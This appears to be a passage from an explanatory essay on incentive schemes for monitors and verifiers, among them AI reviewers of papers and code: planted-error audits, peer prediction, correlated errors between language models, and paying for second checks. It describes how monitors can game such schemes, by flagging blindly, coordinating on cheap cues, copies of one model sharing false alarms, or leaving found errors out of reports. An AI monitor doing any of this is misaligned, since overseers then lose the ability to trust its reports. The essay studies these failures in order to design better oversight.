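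But a reviewer can also catch a planted error without doing the check. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions had no way to open the cited papers, yet it found 58% of the citation errors in machine learning, compared with 18% in astrophysics. Skepthical, which had to open them, found 53% and 47%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had learned the machine-learning literature better. More of the machine-learning errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, also required only general knowledge to catch. To find out whether a reviewer reads the sources, the payer has to plant errors that can be caught only by reading them.

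Missing a planted error doesn't prove that a reviewer failed to look. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one inserted error each, and counted an error as found only if the review listed it as a weakness. The best reviewer found 27% of the errors. In some of the misses, the reviewer had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review. In those cases, someone who saw only the review might conclude that the reviewer needed to search harder, when it needed to report more of what it found.

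### Do inserted errors resemble natural ones?

Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they inserted may not reflect those that occur naturally, but they don't test how far the two differ. Examples from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) show why they might differ. One inserted error changes a speed-up in the abstract from 2.25 to 2.5 times but leaves the correct figure in the results. Another changes the text to say that the researchers trained and evaluated a model on the same data, although the paper elsewhere describes separate sets. A reviewer can catch both by comparing two passages. An author who miscalculated the speed-up would probably repeat the wrong figure throughout, and a reviewer would have to redo the calculation to notice.

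Some benchmarks use natural errors from retracted papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published work. *FLAWS* (2025) points out that people often have to identify these errors by hand, which limits the size of the benchmarks. These benchmarks also contain only errors that somebody has already noticed, so they may leave out the hardest ones.

The way errors are inserted can also make them recognisable. Zubeldia and colleagues had one language model write all the astrophysics errors and another write all the machine-learning ones. A verifier trained on thousands of such edits might learn to recognise the editing model's style. Bottman and Oblomkov's faulty programs, each made by a single small change to a correct solution, carry a similar risk. A developer could test for this by having the same model make harmless edits to correct work. If the verifier flags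 those too, it is reacting to the editing rather than the errors.

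## Can monitors be paid by comparing their reports with one another?

A payer who can't plant convincing mismatches, and can't afford to judge many flags, can still compare different monitors' reports on the same work. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) describes how the US National Science Foundation tried this with grant applications in 2013. Applicants to one programme ranked one another's proposals, and the foundation adjusted the ranking of each applicant's own proposal according to how closely their judgments matched everyone else's.

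Peer prediction schemes pay a monitor based on how its report relates to other monitors' reports, so nobody has to know the truth.

The simplest version pays two reviewers whenever their verdicts match. Suppose both receive the same hundred programs, five of them faulty, and each earns 30 per match, while checking a program costs 1. If both check perfectly, they always agree, and each earns 29 per program after costs. If both flag everything without checking, or both pass everything, they still always agree, and each earns 30.

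If only one reviewer stops checking and passes every program, it matches its honest colleague 95% of the time and earns 28.5, slightly less than it would by checking. But if both reviewers stop, both are better off than if they had both kept checking.

### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, fix this by using more than one item. In the simplest form of their scheme, the payer picks three programs: one that both reviewers judged, one that only the first judged, and one that only the second judged. Each reviewer gains 1 point if the two verdicts on the shared program match, and loses 1 point if the verdicts on the other two programs match. Reviewers who flag everything match as often on the other two programs as on the shared one, so their average score is zero.

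Here are the averages when 20% of programs are faulty:

| The two reviewers | Agreement on the shared program | Agreement on unrelated programs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check perfectly | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Both check and are right 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Both flag everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both flag a random 20% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| One checks perfectly, the other flags everything | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

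The 0.68 is the chance that two unrelated programs are both faulty (0.2 × 0.2) or both sound (0.8 × 0.8). If the base rate is q, and two reviewers are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes, their average score is 2q(1 − q)(2p − 1)².

Flagging everything is still an equilibrium, because a reviewer whose colleague ignores the programs scores zero whatever it does, but it is no longer an attractive one. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium has a higher average score than the one in which everyone works hard and reports honestly. Reviewers score just as well if they all work hard and then report the opposite of what they found, though this seems unlikely in practice. The proof assumes that reviewers can't tell programs apart before they start work. To prevent collusion, the scheme also hides from reviewers whose reports the payer will compare with theirs.

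Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that a few trusted reviewers can remove the lazy equilibrium, even if the payer doesn't know who they are. If a monitor's colleague might be a trusted reviewer, checking earns a positive score on average and blind flagging still doesn't. They stress that this works however small the chance is. But the score also has to cover the cost of checking. If a check costs 1 and everyone else is flagging blindly, a 1% chance of meeting a perfect trusted reviewer makes checking worth only 0.0032 per unit of pay, so the payer has to multiply every score by more than 312. As with audits, payments have to grow as trusted reports get rarer.

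### When mismatches are rare

At a base rate of 1%, two perfect checkers score only 0.02 on average, because chance alone would produce nearly all of their agreement. To cover a checking cost of 1, the payer has to multiply the score by about 50. At a base rate of 0.1%, the multiplier is about 500.

Scores can also be negative, which many workers would not accept. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score before multiplying. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer who checks then earns about 51.5 on average for work that costs 1, and one who flags everything earns 50.5. Almost all of the budget is therefore spent on pay that doesn't depend on checking.

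In *It Takes Two*, Zhao and colleagues get around this by combining peer prediction with the two types of marker that they hide in stages of an AI model's training. Two honest verifiers therefore have something to agree on even if nobody cheats. Each verifier reports finding nothing, a marker of one type or the other, or fraud. The payer looks up the verifier's score in a table, using only this report and another verifier's.

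In their worked example, half of the stages contain a marker, and each verifier repeats a random half of the stages. Two reports of "nothing" earn each verifier 2.10, in units of the cost of repeating one stage. A verifier who reports nothing when the other reports a marker loses 7.16. An honest colleague reports a marker a quarter of the time, so a verifier who always reports nothing without looking loses 0.22 on average. Zhao and colleagues chose the other scores in the same way, so that honest work earns a little more than it costs and every shortcut loses:

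| What the verifier does | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|
| Checks, finds nothing and reports it | +0.22 |
| Checks, finds a marker and reports it | +0.47 |
| Checks, finds fraud and reports it | +0.20 |
| Reports nothing without checking | −0.22 |
| Reports a marker without checking | −0.90 |
| Reports fraud without checking | −0.20 |

All of these figures except those in the third row assume no fraud, but the incentives still favor honest verification as long as fewer than about 4.5% of stages are fraudulent. The verifier's dilemma described earlier therefore disappears, and honest provers and honest verifiers can coexist in equilibrium.

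For the scheme to work, the payer must know the cost of checking, the share of stages with markers and how often a check finds a marker. Verifiers' observations must be independent given the true state of the stage, and nearly all the other verifiers must be honest. For this table of scores, the general proof holds only if at most about 1.4% of the others misbehave, although larger payments can raise that limit.

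If all the verifiers stop checking and report "nothing", each earns 2.10 per stage at no cost, compared with about 0.28 after costs for honest work. No verifier gains by being the first to start checking again. A payer with a list of the markers would notice immediately, but the scheme is meant for blockchains, where no trusted party holds such a list.

Smaller groups can also gain by having one member do the work and the rest copy the result. Zhao and colleagues consider this fairly harmless, since at least one member looked, and compare such a group to a single verifier with extra votes. It is more harmful if the payer hired several verifiers to catch one another's mistakes.

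### Agreeing on something other than the truth

In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, a reviewer who does no work can do no better than a coin toss, but real reviewers can learn a great deal without working. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students grading one another's essays. Every student can see an essay's length, formatting and number of grammatical mistakes without really reading it.

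In their model, each monitor can either make an effort to observe a useful signal of an item's quality or observe a cue that takes no effort. In the simplest case, the cue is unrelated to quality, but all monitors see the same one.

Suppose two code reviewers flag every program of more than 300 lines, and length has nothing to do with faults. If 20% of programs are that long, the reviewers always agree when they review the same program, and agree 68% of the time when they review different ones. They score 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, the same as two perfect checkers, without doing the work of checking. If half of the programs are that long, they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is more than they could score by finding the faults.

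Gao and colleagues prove that for every scheme that bases pay only on the reports and doesn't rely on knowing in advance how the signals are distributed, there is a setting in which all the monitors are better off reporting the cue. The proof uses a cue that follows the same statistical pattern as the truth. Monitors who report it earn the same pay without the effort of checking, and no one can tell from the reports whether they are describing the cue or the truth.

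The obvious remedy is to compare some reports with a trusted one, such as a teaching assistant's grade. The payer must then decide how to pay for the unaudited reports. Peer prediction seems a natural choice because it uses information that would otherwise go unused. Gao and colleagues compared it with paying a flat amount for each unaudited report.

In the earlier reviewer example, 20% of programs are faulty and half of all programs are long. Suppose an audit scores a report against a trusted verdict as before and pays 30 per point, while each check costs the reviewer 1. An audited reviewer who checks perfectly earns 9.6 on average, and one who judges by length earns nothing.

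- With flat pay for unaudited reports, checking is the better choice if the audited share a satisfies 9.6a > 1, which is about 10%.
- With peer prediction, going by length still earns 15 on every unaudited report if the other reviewer does the same. Both reviewers checking beats both going by length only if the payer audits at least 43% of reports. Going by length remains an equilibrium until the payer audits about 65%.

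Peer prediction therefore makes the audits less effective, because it pays reviewers for agreeing with the others while the audits pay them for departing from the others' reports. Gao and colleagues prove that, if monitors share a suitable cue, flat pay never needs more audits than any of the general-purpose peer prediction schemes they knew of. Flat pay also gives a stronger guarantee, since it makes checking a reviewer's best choice whatever the others do.

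This contradicts Dasgupta and Ghosh, who dismiss random checking by the payer as too wasteful at scale. The disagreement depends on whether monitors have a cue they can all use without effort, and they usually do. But people may not coordinate on it. Gao and colleagues report that participants answered truthfully in some peer prediction experiments, but settled on uninformative answers in one. They also report that a grading system with random audits and no peer prediction worked well over three years in a large university class.

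Their comparison counts audits but not the amount paid out. That is reasonable when the payment is a grade or a reward in reinforcement learning, which a developer can multiply by ten at no cost. An employer would also have to consider the wage bill.

Another arrangement uses trusted reports only at the top. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme, proposed by de Alfaro and colleagues, in which teachers check one layer of students, whose grades are then used to check the next layer, and so on down. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium in every layer. But each student has to know which layer they are in. Strulovici's chain runs in the opposite direction and has no trusted monitor at either end.

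### Monitors built from the same model

Human reviewers who want to base their reports on program length have to agree on that somehow, but two copies of one language model don't need to, because they have the same training and are likely to react to the same features. For instance, repeated runs of Kong and colleagues' proof verifier agreed far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

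Peer prediction can reward such shared mistakes. Two copies that always agree score 2r(1 − r) on average, where r is the share of programs they flag. If they flag exactly the 20% that are faulty, they score 0.32. If they also flag the one in ten sound programs that look untidy, r rises to 28% and the score to 0.40. The score keeps rising until they flag half of all programs. A developer who trained a verifier by comparing it with its own copies could therefore teach it to raise false alarms, as long as every copy raised the same ones.

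Using different models would help if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
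|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

In the HELM data, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often, other things being equal. When one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement was more than 5 points higher. The most accurate models therefore shared many errors even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

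They also tried using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was larger for models from the grader's own company.

None of these tests involved checking someone else's work, and the collections mostly predate current models. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, if one wrong option is more tempting than the others. The 60% figure is less relevant when monitors report only pass or fail, because two monitors that are both wrong about an item then agree automatically. The payer needs to know how often that happens. The figure is more relevant when the payer compares the faults that monitors name. Two blind flaggers that invented faults at random would seldom name the same one, but two language models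 might well both write "off by one".

To be cautious, whoever rewards the monitors could pair a model with a different kind of monitor, such as a person or a testing program. But a trusted report from the person or the program could also serve as an audit.

### What a second check costs

Comparing reports requires at least two monitors to do the same work. *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2013) calculates the cost for a website that hires people online to look for obscene images. Looking at an image costs a worker 2 cents' worth of time, and 5% of images are obscene. The website can't verify reports, see whether workers looked, or fine them.

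If the firm gives each image to two workers and pays them only when they agree, a worker who approves everything without looking still gets paid 95% of the time. Looking raises the chance of payment by only 5 percentage points, so the wage has to be at least 40 cents to make up for 2 cents of effort. With two workers, each image costs 80 cents.

Bundling makes this much cheaper. Suppose a worker receives ten images and loses the whole payment if any report conflicts with a colleague's. If a second worker sees every image, a worker who approves all ten without looking loses the payment about 40% of the time. The cost falls to just under 10 cents per image, and the firm does best by giving about 80% of the images to a second worker. By Bohren and Kravitz's formula, bundles of 100 would cut the cost to about 3 cents per image, with a second worker seeing roughly 28% of them.

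The firm could spend even less, about 5 cents with bundles of ten, by paying workers only if a second worker had confirmed all their images. Bohren and Kravitz reject this as implausible, because the firm could then avoid paying anyone by not hiring the second worker.

But the example assumes that anyone who looks at an image judges it correctly. Suppose each worker makes independent mistakes on 2% of images, and a second worker sees every image. Two diligent workers would then agree on all ten only 67% of the time, and a worker who approved everything would match a diligent colleague 49% of the time. The average cost would rise from 10 cents per image to about 15, and diligent workers would go unpaid for a third of their bundles. With bundles of 100, the average cost would be only about 4 cents, but diligent workers would get paid for fewer than one bundle in fifty, which few would accept.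 Code reviewers disagree much more often, so they would need small bundles or a rule that tolerates some disagreement.

The contract also has the weakness of plain agreement. If all the workers approve everything, they all get paid.

Azrieli studies experts who choose how much effort to make. He finds that the cheapest contract that induces any given level of effort pays them only when all their reports match. Unless both answers are equally likely beforehand, this contract costs more than the payer would need to spend if he could verify what the experts found, because an expert can make less effort and report the likelier answer.

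He accepts that experts could match their reports without checking, but argues that this may be hard if they can't communicate and neither answer stands out. Checking then gives them something to coordinate on. This defence is weaker for code review, where most programs are sound and "pass" is the obvious answer. It is stronger for a test set with equal numbers of faulty and sound programs, provided that the reviewers share no other cue.

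Azrieli also finds that spreading a fixed amount of effort over many experts is a poor use of it. Two experts who are right 87.5% and 62.5% of the time are more useful, for any decision, than two who are each right 75% of the time, and that second pair is more useful than three experts who are each right two-thirds of the time. If faulty and sound programs are equally common, a payer who makes the best use of the reports reaches the right verdict 87.5% of the time with the first pair, 75% with the second and 74% with the three experts. The uneven pair can cost more, because each extra bit of accuracy takes more effort than the last. But dividing the work among a large panel of careless monitors raises the cost and lowers the quality of the information, even if they all report honestly.
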